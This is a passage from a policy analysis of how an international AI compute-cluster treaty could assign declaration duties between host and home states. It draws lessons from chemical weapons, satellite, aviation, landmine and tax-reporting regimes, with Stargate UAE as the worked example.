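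The OPCW's *Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008) contains separate forms for each of the two states. Each state fills in one form per location and gives map coordinates to the nearest second, tied to a feature such as a site entrance or road junction. A state may give either the place where the weapons were abandoned or the place where they are now stored, so two governments reporting honestly could list different locations for the same weapons.

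The OPCW then inspects the weapons and, if necessary, establishes where they came from and who left them. It reports to both states, and either can take a disagreement to the OPCW's Executive Council. The state that left the weapons must supply the money, technology and experts to destroy them, which gives it a financial reason to report fewer weapons and the other state a reason to report more.

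Despite those opposing interests, China and Japan nearly agree about the chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China by the end of the Second World War. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, according to the OPCW, which doesn't explain the difference of 12. The OPCW treats the figures as two descriptions of one stock and doesn't add them together. Destruction teams had dealt with 118,620 of the items.

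The close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The two governments work together to excavate and destroy the weapons, and the OPCW held two three-way meetings with them in 2024, so their figures probably come largely from the same counts. The figures also cover only weapons that someone has found and declared. If a cluster's operator hid a hall from both governments, their declarations could match perfectly and both omit it.

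Matching declarations are also uncommon. Four states have reported abandoned weapons on their territory, but only Japan has reported leaving any in another country. The OPCW doesn't explain why the other declarations are missing. A state may dispute that it left the weapons, for example, or nobody may know whose they were. The second state would be easier to identify under a cluster treaty, because B approves the construction and can ask who owns the operator.

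### Chemicals that cross a border

Trade in chemicals is a better test of double declaration, because it produces hundreds of pairs of figures a year. The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Each year, the exporting and importing states both report how much they traded of the chemicals in Schedule 2, which have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3, which industry makes in large quantities.

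The OPCW compares the two reports and records a discrepancy if they differ by more than the chemical's threshold. According to the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), this is the same threshold that determines whether a plant handling the chemical is declarable. For Schedule 3 chemicals it is 30 tonnes. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the American think tank the Stimson Center, explains that a discrepancy also arises when one state declares a large enough trade and the other declares none. The Stimson Center gives the figures for 2019 trade, and the OPCW gives those for 2023.

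| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share with discrepancies | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The two states therefore disagreed about seven in ten of the larger transfers, and the rate barely changed in four years. Most of the causes the OPCW names are innocent. Its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) lists differences in national rules and in how governments collected the data as the most common causes of the 2015 discrepancies. For example, some governments get their figures from importers and exporters, and others from customs officials or licences.

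The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes several causes, of which typing mistakes are among the most frequent. An official may report litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes" where the comma marks a decimal, which means one and a half tonnes. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's report for one year and the importer's report for the next, which creates a discrepancy in both years. An exporter may name a country that the goods only passed through. Chemicals may also enter a free port or free trade zone without the responsible government knowing.

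Reporting thresholds can produce discrepancies even when every official counts correctly. In one of the OPCW's examples, state A counts mixtures that contain more than 10% of a chemical, while state B counts only those above 30%, so A reports exports of 25.8 tonnes and B reports imports of 21 tonnes. In another example, both states use a one-tonne threshold but apply it to each company instead of to the national total. This leaves small traders out of both states' figures, and the exporter reports 1.2 tonnes while the importer reports 2.6 tonnes.

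Similar mistakes would occur with clusters. If one state declared G42's licensed GB300 chips by number, as 35,000, and the other by computing capacity, as about 119,000 H100-equivalents, the figures would differ by a factor of more than three even though both were correct. Chips in a customs warehouse or a box of spares would cause smaller differences.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took eleven years to agree on how to define "import" and "export". In 2008 they defined both as the physical movement of chemicals from a place under one state's jurisdiction or control to a place under another's, excluding transit countries. The definition is voluntary, and in 2017 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had adopted it. A cluster treaty would do better to include binding definitions of "chip", "installed" and "site" in its text before any state files a declaration.

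A discrepancy rate of 70% makes the check much less useful, though it doesn't mean that anyone has diverted 70% of the shipments. A stolen consignment would look at first like one more typing error. The reply form has an option for states that have checked their records and found no mistake, so a discrepancy can remain unexplained after both governments have looked into it.

Double declaration works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin. Both the sender and the receiver notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, and only the receiver did so for the other. The transfers are few, and states normally have to notify the OPCW of each one 30 days in advance instead of reporting a yearly total. A register of very large clusters would resemble these records more than the general trade figures, since each cluster would have its own entry and stay in one place. A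 register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, as in the MIRI draft, would be closer to the trade figures.

Under OPCW guidance, officials resolving a discrepancy should also refer to the other state by a code in ordinary emails and send confidential details through a secure system or by hand. This protects the information in transit, but the two governments will usually still learn each other's figures. For a cluster, A would learn how many chips B thinks are there.

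### Satellites: the states choose who registers

The Registration Convention of 1975, which set up the UN's register of space objects, avoids duplicate entries by having one state register each object. The duty falls on the "launching State", meaning a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If A buys a launch from B's territory, both are launching states and must decide jointly which of them will register the satellite. That state enters it in its own register and sends the UN the date and place of launch, the basic orbit, the satellite's general function and the names of the launching states.

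Under the Liability Convention of 1972, states that jointly launch a satellite are each liable for all the damage it causes, whichever of them registered it. A cluster treaty could likewise let one state declare the cluster without making that state solely responsible for it. B could file a declaration naming both states, while A remained answerable for hiding part of the cluster.

The arrangement works only if the states talk to each other, and the Registration Convention has no rule for who registers the satellite if they disagree. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that the state whose territory or facility hosts a launch should contact the others if they have no agreement. Sales in orbit are another problem. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it was not a launching state of several satellites that New Skies, a Dutch company, had acquired in orbit and was operating, although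 it accepted international responsibility for their operation. A treaty that fixed the declaring state when a cluster opened would have the same problem if a foreign company later bought the chips.

### Aircraft: one nationality and transferable duties

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives an aircraft the nationality of the state where it is registered and does not let it be validly registered in two states at once. That state is normally responsible for the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences, though the owner can move the aircraft to another state's register.

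This became awkward as airlines leased more aircraft from foreign companies. A plane registered in one country could fly for years for an airline in another, far from the inspectors responsible for it. In 1980 the parties adopted Article 83 bis, which took effect in 1997. It lets the state of registry transfer some or all of its safety duties, and responsibility for them, by agreement to the state where the operator has its main place of business. Other parties to the article must recognise the transfer once the two states have registered the agreement with the International Civil Aviation Organization and made it public, or have notified them directly.

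For the cluster, the equivalent would be a single entry under B's name and an agreement that A will supply some of the information for it, such as details of chip purchases and the network design. The treaty body would need a copy of the agreement, or it would keep sending its questions about the network to B.

The aviation rule can fail, as it did in 2022. Many aircraft that Russian airlines leased from foreign owners were on Bermuda's register, and Bermuda had kept responsibility for their airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine and sanctions cut off support for the aircraft, Bermuda suspended their certificates. Russia then let its airlines register leased aircraft in Russia without the owners' consent, and hundreds of planes ended up on two registers, which the Convention bans. Russia could keep flying them at home because they were on its territory. If A and B had a dispute over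 a cluster, B would have the same advantage, whatever they had agreed about who declares it.

### Matching two declarations of one cluster

If both states declare the same cluster, the treaty body needs a way to get one count from the two declarations. Suppose every chip in the running example is an H100, so the number of chips equals the number of H100-equivalents. A declares 92,000 chips as of 31 March, and B declares 100,000 as of 30 June. Without matching rules, the treaty body might record two clusters with a total of 192,000 chips.

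A shared site identifier keeps the treaty body from counting the cluster twice. The body issues a number when it receives the first declaration and ties that number to the coordinates of the main gate and a list of the halls. Both governments put the number on every later filing, even if B lists the cluster under the subsidiary's name and A lists it under the parent's. The body can then tell that the filings describe one site and that their chip counts differ by 8,000.

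Next, the treaty sets a common reference date of 30 June for all declarations. A asks the parent company again and learns that engineers installed another 5,000 chips after 31 March, which brings A's figure to 97,000. The difference falls to 3,000.

The treaty also needs a counting rule. Suppose it counts chips installed in servers, leaves out spares in boxes, and counts each serial number once. B finds that 1,000 of its chips are spares and reduces its figure to 99,000. The treaty body compares the serial numbers and finds all 97,000 of A's chips on B's list, so the total is the number on B's list plus the number on A's, minus the number on both:

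99,000 + 97,000 − 97,000 = 99,000

| Stage | B's figure | A's figure | What the treaty body has |
|---|---|---|---|
| As filed | 100,000 on 30 June | 92,000 on 31 March | 192,000 if it adds them |
| Shared site identifier | 100,000 | 92,000 | One site, 8,000 apart |
| Common date of 30 June | 100,000 | 97,000 | One site, 3,000 apart |
| Installed chips, each counted once | 99,000 | 97,000 | A total of 99,000 and a query about 2,000 |

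The query goes to both governments. The 2,000 chips might belong to another company that rents space in the hall, in which case A's declaration is correct for its own company. The subsidiary might have bought the chips locally without telling the parent, or the parent might have left them out of its report. If the governments' answers didn't settle the question, B, as the host state, could admit inspectors to the hall.

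Comparing serial numbers catches errors that comparing totals would miss. If each state declared 99,000 chips but only 98,000 serial numbers appeared on both lists, the totals would match even though, assuming both lists were genuine, the site held 100,000 chips. However, the treaty body would have to hold a full inventory from each state.

The treaty also has to specify how large a difference triggers a query. The OPCW uses the declaration threshold, which would work badly for clusters. Under the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a difference of 17 chips would trigger a query at a site with 99,000. Under the 2024 American proposal's threshold of about 101,000 H100s, the missing 2,000 would never trigger one. A tolerance of 1% of the larger figure, or 990 chips here, would avoid both results.

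While a query is open, the treaty body could keep the 99,000 chips on the register, so that neither state gained by delaying its answer. If each state had its own cap, however, the treaty would also need a rule for whose cap the chips count against, because matching prevents double counting but doesn't assign the chips to A or B.

The two figures check each other only if they come from different records. In the running example, the subsidiary reports to B and the parent reports to A, but the same engineer might prepare both reports from one spreadsheet. B could compare its report with the cluster's electricity use. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE imply 790 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 99,000 chips would draw about 78 MW, and the disputed 2,000 would draw about 1.6 MW. B could therefore detect a report that omitted half the cluster, but probably not one that omitted 2%. A could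 check the parent's figure against the chip suppliers' sales records, which would be more precise. The records are more likely to be independent at Stargate UAE, where different companies probably own and run the chips.

### Four rules compared

The table compares four rules for a cluster that a company from one party runs in another.

| Rule | Completeness | Burden | Detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
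| Host state only | High, if the host's law covers every operator on its territory | One filing | Depends on inspections, satellite images and supply records |
| Home state only | Lower, because ownership may be unclear and subsidiaries may fall outside the home state's reporting law | One filing, after tracing who owns or runs the cluster | Weak, because the home state can't enter the site |
| Both states, with one count | Highest, because one state may list a cluster that the other missed | Two filings, matching and queries | Strongest, if the two states use different records |
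| One state chosen by agreement | Depends on the states agreeing about every cluster | One filing, plus negotiation | Depends on which state they choose |

A home-state rule works worst when both states are parties to the treaty. A single filing might not cover every cluster in a building. A hall in Abu Dhabi, for example, might hold chips that belong to companies from four countries, and the treaty body would have to combine four filings to get a full account of the site.

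An agreement between the states lets them assign the declaration to whichever of them knows more about the cluster. This suits a few giant sites with detailed contracts. For thousands of small clusters, negotiating the agreements would take more work than making the declarations, and each state might assume that the other had agreed to file.

The choice between a host-only rule and double declaration depends mainly on size. The OPCW's experience suggests that states can match a few dozen individually listed items almost perfectly but struggle with hundreds of aggregated ones. Late filing also makes matching harder. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states (about 75%) that sent the OPCW their yearly declarations of past activities met the deadline. If cluster declarations were equally punctual and the two states' delays were independent, both filings would arrive on time for only about 56% of clusters.

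Double declaration is therefore easier to justify for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents than for three servers in a foreign office. A missing 2% of the larger cluster is 2,000 chips, which is 125 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a cluster. The three servers hold 24 chips in total.

The home state's filing could also be much shorter than the host's. To check B's total, A needs to send only the site identifier, the reference date and the number of installed chips that its company owns or runs there. Adding the serial numbers would let the treaty body find errors that cancel out in the total. A could leave out the floor plans, power supply and network diagrams, which B would already have declared, so the second filing would reveal fewer secrets than a full declaration.

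## What if the host state or the home state is outside the treaty?

A treaty can divide the work of declaring a cluster between states A and B only if both have joined it. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main agreement on how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a "third State" without that state's consent. A third state is one that has not consented to the treaty or for which the treaty is not in force. A state that had signed an AI treaty but not ratified it would still be a third state. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but governments treat Article 34 as customary law, which applies to all states.

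The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. A third state can accept a duty in writing without joining the treaty, and a treaty's rule can become custom and then apply to non-parties. Custom would not help a new register of clusters, because it forms from what many states do over time. Written acceptance might help, since B could agree to one clause of a treaty it did not want to join.

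### The four combinations

The table applies three rules to the cluster that A's company runs in B. The home rule here expressly covers parent companies.

| Parties to the treaty | Host state declares | Home state declares | Both declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A and B |
| Only B, the host | B | Nobody | B |
| Only A, the home state | Nobody | A | A |
| Neither | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

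A host rule does not cover clusters that the parties' companies run in non-party states. If the United States joined and the UAE did not, Stargate UAE would go undeclared even though American companies ran it. A home rule does not cover clusters that companies from non-party states run on the parties' soil. If G42 ran a cluster in Texas and the UAE had not joined, the United States would have no duty to declare it, even though American officials could enter the building.

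Requiring both states to declare leaves only the bottom row uncovered, provided that the treaty names parent companies.

### When only the home state has joined

If the host state is outside the treaty, the home state can still order the parent company to report the cluster, but neither the home state nor the treaty body can send inspectors, because the host state never agreed to admit them. The host state could refuse them even if the treaty obliged the home state to take "all necessary measures" to secure access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The treaty body would then have to check the home state's figures against sales records and satellite pictures.

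B could also bar the subsidiary from sending information abroad and, as a non-party, would not have agreed to waive such a ban.

Written acceptance can partly solve both problems. The parties must have intended the clause to create a duty for B, and B must expressly accept that duty. The parties could therefore write a short clause for non-party hosts to accept, obliging them to admit inspectors to listed sites and to let companies report. Unless everyone agreed otherwise, the parties could not later change B's duty without B's consent, which would give B some security. A Gulf government might prefer this to full membership if it did not want to declare its own companies' clusters. America's European allies did something similar in 1987, when they agreed separately to admit Soviet missile inspectors.

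### The incentive to build outside

Companies may choose to build where the rules are lightest, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. A duty to declare would rarely be reason enough to do so, because filing a report costs little compared with a cluster worth billions of dollars. The limits that come with the declaration give companies a stronger reason. Under the MIRI draft's cap on training, for example, a run on the cluster in B would have to stop within three hours, but in a non-party state the same machines could run for months.

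There is little evidence that AI companies would move to avoid a rule. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, treats regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for states to make rules together. It compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. These findings are judgements about incentives, and nobody appears to have counted clusters that moved to avoid a rule.

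The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 is indirect evidence, since the department wrote it to stop this kind of evasion through rented computing power. Renting is much easier than relocating, though, because a developer can send a training job to another country in minutes, while a new 200 MW site needs land, buildings and a power supply. Arbitrage would probably first affect where developers rent and where companies build their next cluster, and existing sites would mostly stay where they are.

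Governments also exploit gaps in treaties. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from LawAI, describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system whose missiles would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, which did not count as being "in orbit". The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban covering such missiles until 1979. The gap in a host-only cluster rule would be easier to spot, since anyone could read the list of non-parties.

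### When only the host state has joined: American landmines

If host state B has joined the treaty and home state A has not, a host rule requires B to declare the cluster. B might still deny that the cluster is its responsibility, as several governments did with American landmines on their territory.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or near them. Article 4 gives each party four years to destroy the stockpiled mines that it owns or possesses, or that are under its "jurisdiction or control". Article 7 requires each party to report the number and type of these mines to the UN within 180 days and to update the report every year.

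The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, according to *United States* (2020) by The Monitor, a research project that tracks compliance with the treaty. It had about 10.4 million antipersonnel mines in 2002 and about 3 million in 2014. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the remaining American prohibition on using them, according to *Understanding Landmines* by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group.

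American forces kept some of their mines in countries that had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The table combines the numbers in Human Rights Watch's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002) with the positions in its *Joint Operations, Foreign Stockpiling, and Transit* (2005). It also includes Tajikistan, where the mines were Russian, because Russia has not joined either.

| Host | Foreign mines on its territory | Response |
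|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 | Had them removed by November 2002 |
| Japan | 115,000 | Said they were not under its jurisdiction or control |
| Germany | 112,000 | The same |
| Tajikistan | 18,200 (Russian) | Declared them |
| Qatar | 11,000 | No comment by 2002; by 2005, the same as Japan |
| United Kingdom, at Diego Garcia | 10,000 | The same as Japan |
| Italy | None left by 2002 | Had them removed; announced in May 2000 |
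| Spain | None left by 2002 | Had them removed in November 1999 |

Only Tajikistan declared the mines in its treaty report, and The Monitor's *Mine Ban Treaty Special Issues of Concern* (2014) found that this was still true nine years later. The host states in the table had about 389,000 foreign mines on their territory in the early 2000s, and their reports covered about 5% of them.

The International Law Commission defines jurisdiction to cover everything on a state's territory, and by that definition the four hosts that denied responsibility were wrong. They probably relied on agreements that leave American forces in charge of their own weapons. Britain's case was slightly different because the mines at Diego Garcia were aboard supply ships, and Human Rights Watch asked what would happen if the Americans moved them ashore. Yet Britain is among the 32 parties that The Monitor lists as saying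 that the treaty prohibits transit through, or foreign stockpiling on, national territory, so a government can accept the rule in general and still deny that it applies to a case on its own soil.

The UAE would find this argument harder to make about Stargate UAE, because the site is not a foreign base and an Emirati company is building it. The argument would be stronger for an American military cluster inside Al Dhafra Air Base, or for an AI hub where Saudi Arabia had let American law apply.

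The Mine Ban Treaty's reporting clause refers to jurisdiction and control but not to territory, while Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention names territory first and then adds other places under a party's jurisdiction or control. A cluster treaty could require each party to declare every cluster "on its territory, whoever owns or operates it". This wording would leave a host less room to argue that it need not declare a foreign-owned cluster.

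Besides denying or declaring, a host can require removal, as Norway did. Its bilateral agreement with the United States required the mines to be removed by 1 March 2003, the day Norway's own four-year deadline ran out. B could likewise tell a foreign company to accept declaration and inspection or remove its chips. But Norway never listed the mines in its treaty reports, although they stayed in the country for more than three years after the treaty took effect there. A cluster treaty should require a declaration even when the host expects the chips to be removed.

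### Limits on trade with non-parties

The parties can also put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by restricting trade, with stricter rules for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only to other parties, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Since 2000, three years after the Convention took effect, parties have also been barred from sending Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or receiving them from non-parties.

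Parties may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, to non-parties. The seller's government must first obtain an end-use certificate from the buyer's government. The certificate lists the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. In it, the buyer's government also promises that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not transfer them again. Sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties required the same certificate during the treaty's first three years in force.

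None of this conflicts with Article 34, because only the parties have duties. The non-party just can't buy the chips. It might challenge the ban on sales under world trade rules, and the parties would then probably invoke the exception for essential security interests.

A ban on sending large numbers of AI chips to non-parties would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedule 2 model, and the MIRI draft's presumption of denial comes close to it. How well the ban worked would depend on which states joined. The Convention has 193 parties, which leaves a non-party few states to buy from. A cluster treaty that included the United States and Taiwan would cover the designer and the manufacturer of most advanced chips. If the United States stayed out, Nvidia could keep selling to any buyer American law allowed.

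The Schedule 3 model may be more useful for a register, because an end-use certificate for chips would contain much of the same information as a declaration. To buy 100,000 chips, B's government would have to certify the quantity, their purpose, and the name and address of the data centre, but it would not have to join the treaty. However, a certificate describes only one shipment, and a register must describe the whole site as it currently stands. The parties could therefore require each new certificate to list the chips already there, and make inspection a condition of sale.

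Parties could also adopt an equivalent of the rule against receiving Schedule 2 chemicals, forbidding their companies to rent computing power from undeclared clusters in non-party states. The cluster's owner would then lose customers as well as supplies, which matters for a site built to sell computing to foreigners.

Trade limits do not reach chips that are already installed, and a long transition would add to their number. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these were GB300s, each would equal about 3.4 H100s, so a three-year delay like the one for Schedule 2 would let in about a million H100-equivalents:

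3 × 100,000 × 3.4 ≈ 1,020,000

The parties would still have some influence over those machines. Chips fail, and operators want newer ones, so suppliers in party states could refuse replacements and upgrades until the operator declared what it had. An operator content with its old chips, or able to buy from a non-party, would have no reason to comply. If A had joined, its order to the parent company would cover the installed chips too.

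### How tax authorities get a report when the parent's state fails to supply it

Tax authorities have a similar problem with multinational companies, and their solution specifies what happens when the state that would normally act does not. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, developed it as Action 13 of its project against companies shifting profits to low-tax countries. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) contains a model law that governments can adapt.

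Under the model law, a group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets for each country where it operates. It also lists its entities in each country, including branches that keep separate accounts, so it cannot leave out a business by choosing a different legal form. The ultimate parent files the report with the tax authority where it is resident. That authority automatically sends the report to the other countries where the group operates, if those countries have an agreement with it to exchange reports.

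A country that hosts only a subsidiary may require the subsidiary to file the report instead, which the OECD calls local filing. The model law lists three triggers, in this order:

1. The parent has no obligation to file a report in its own country.
2. The parent's country and the host country have a tax treaty or similar agreement that allows exchange, but by the filing deadline they have no working arrangement for exchanging these reports.
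3. The parent's country has an arrangement but has persistently failed to send reports it holds, or has suspended exchange for reasons the arrangement does not allow. The model law calls this "Systemic Failure", and the host's tax authority must notify the subsidiary of it.

The group can still avoid local filing by appointing one of its companies in another country as a "surrogate parent" to file for the whole group, provided that country requires such reports and exchanges them with the host. Each subsidiary must also tell its local authority which company will file and where.

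The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) narrows these triggers. The first does not apply when the parent's country exempts the parent from filing in line with the common standard, for example because the group is too small. A temporary suspension that the exchange arrangement permits is not a systemic failure. The guidance also says that countries are not meant to exchange locally filed reports automatically under the standard, because several reports on one group could "overwhelm and confuse" tax administrations. A cluster register would have the same problem if several states filed fallback declarations for one site.

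According to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through Country-by-Country Reporting* (2025), more than 120 jurisdictions have laws requiring these reports, covering almost all groups above the threshold, and there are more than 4,900 bilateral relationships for exchanging them.

The second trigger leaves a gap when the two countries have no tax agreement at all and the parent files at home. No trigger then applies, so the host gets no report and is not allowed to demand one from the subsidiary. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, objects that the OECD discourages local filing, and that a developing country waiting for agreements risks a bad peer review if it demands reports outside the model law. Viet Nam can get the information without local filing. Its law requires a local company to obtain a copy of any report its foreign parent must file and to hand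 it over on request, according to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*.

For clusters, the order should be reversed, with the host state first. Tax authorities ask the parent first because it holds the group's accounts, but a cluster is in one place, and only the host state can send someone to look at it. Naming a fallback and defining when it applies would work well for clusters too, as would letting a state ask a local subsidiary about the whole group. If neither A nor B had joined the treaty, a third state, C, could require A's company to report the cluster in B as a condition of doing business in C.

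### A fallback rule in steps

A treaty could combine these remedies as follows:

1. The host state declares every cluster on its territory, whoever owns or runs it and whatever hosting agreement applies.
2. If the host is outside the treaty, or the treaty body finds that it has persistently failed to declare, the home state of each company that owns or runs chips there declares them. This includes chips that the company's foreign subsidiaries own or run.
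3. If the home state is also outside or failing, any party where the company's group has a subsidiary or branch must require a report on the group's clusters in that host. The group may choose one party to receive the report and declare the clusters.
4. If no party has authority over any company in the group, the parties whose firms supplied the chips report the shipments. All parties then refuse the operator new chips, spare parts and business until someone declares the cluster and inspectors can visit it.

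The second step would fail if A had no reporting requirement already in place. Suppose the UAE joined, declared Stargate UAE for five years and then withdrew. If American companies had never had to report clusters abroad to their own government, the United States would need a new law before it could take over. A could avoid this by requiring regular reports from its companies while B was still declaring and keeping them on file, much as Viet Nam has local companies keep a copy of the parent's report. Fallback filings should use the site identifier from earlier declarations so that the treaty body would not count the chips again.

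The table tests the rule on Stargate UAE.

| Parties to the treaty | Who declares | Can inspectors enter? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and United States | UAE, under step 1 | Yes | The UAE may know little about a tenant's chips |
| Only the UAE | UAE, under step 1 | Yes | The United States need not help check the figures |
| Only the United States | United States, under step 2, because OpenAI and Oracle run the machines | Only if the UAE agrees | The declaration rests on the companies' own reports |
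| Neither | A party where OpenAI or Oracle has a subsidiary or branch, under step 3 | Only if the UAE agrees | The local subsidiary may not have the information |

The case in the bottom row depends most on companies' cooperation. If Britain had joined and OpenAI had a British subsidiary, Britain could fine the subsidiary for failing to report. The subsidiary might truthfully answer that it sold subscriptions and knew nothing about a data hall in Abu Dhabi. Tax law already puts local companies in this position by making them file for the whole group. OpenAI would have to weigh supplying the figures against leaving the British market. The last step would also be weak in this row, because the United States, as a non-party, would not have to report or stop Nvidia's sales.

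The rule cannot cover a cluster when neither state has joined the treaty, the company has no business in any party, and the chips come from a non-party supplier. For example, a state-owned company might build a cluster in a friendly country with chips made at home. The parties might see the building and its cooling units by satellite, but none of them could legally order anyone involved to report how many chips were inside.
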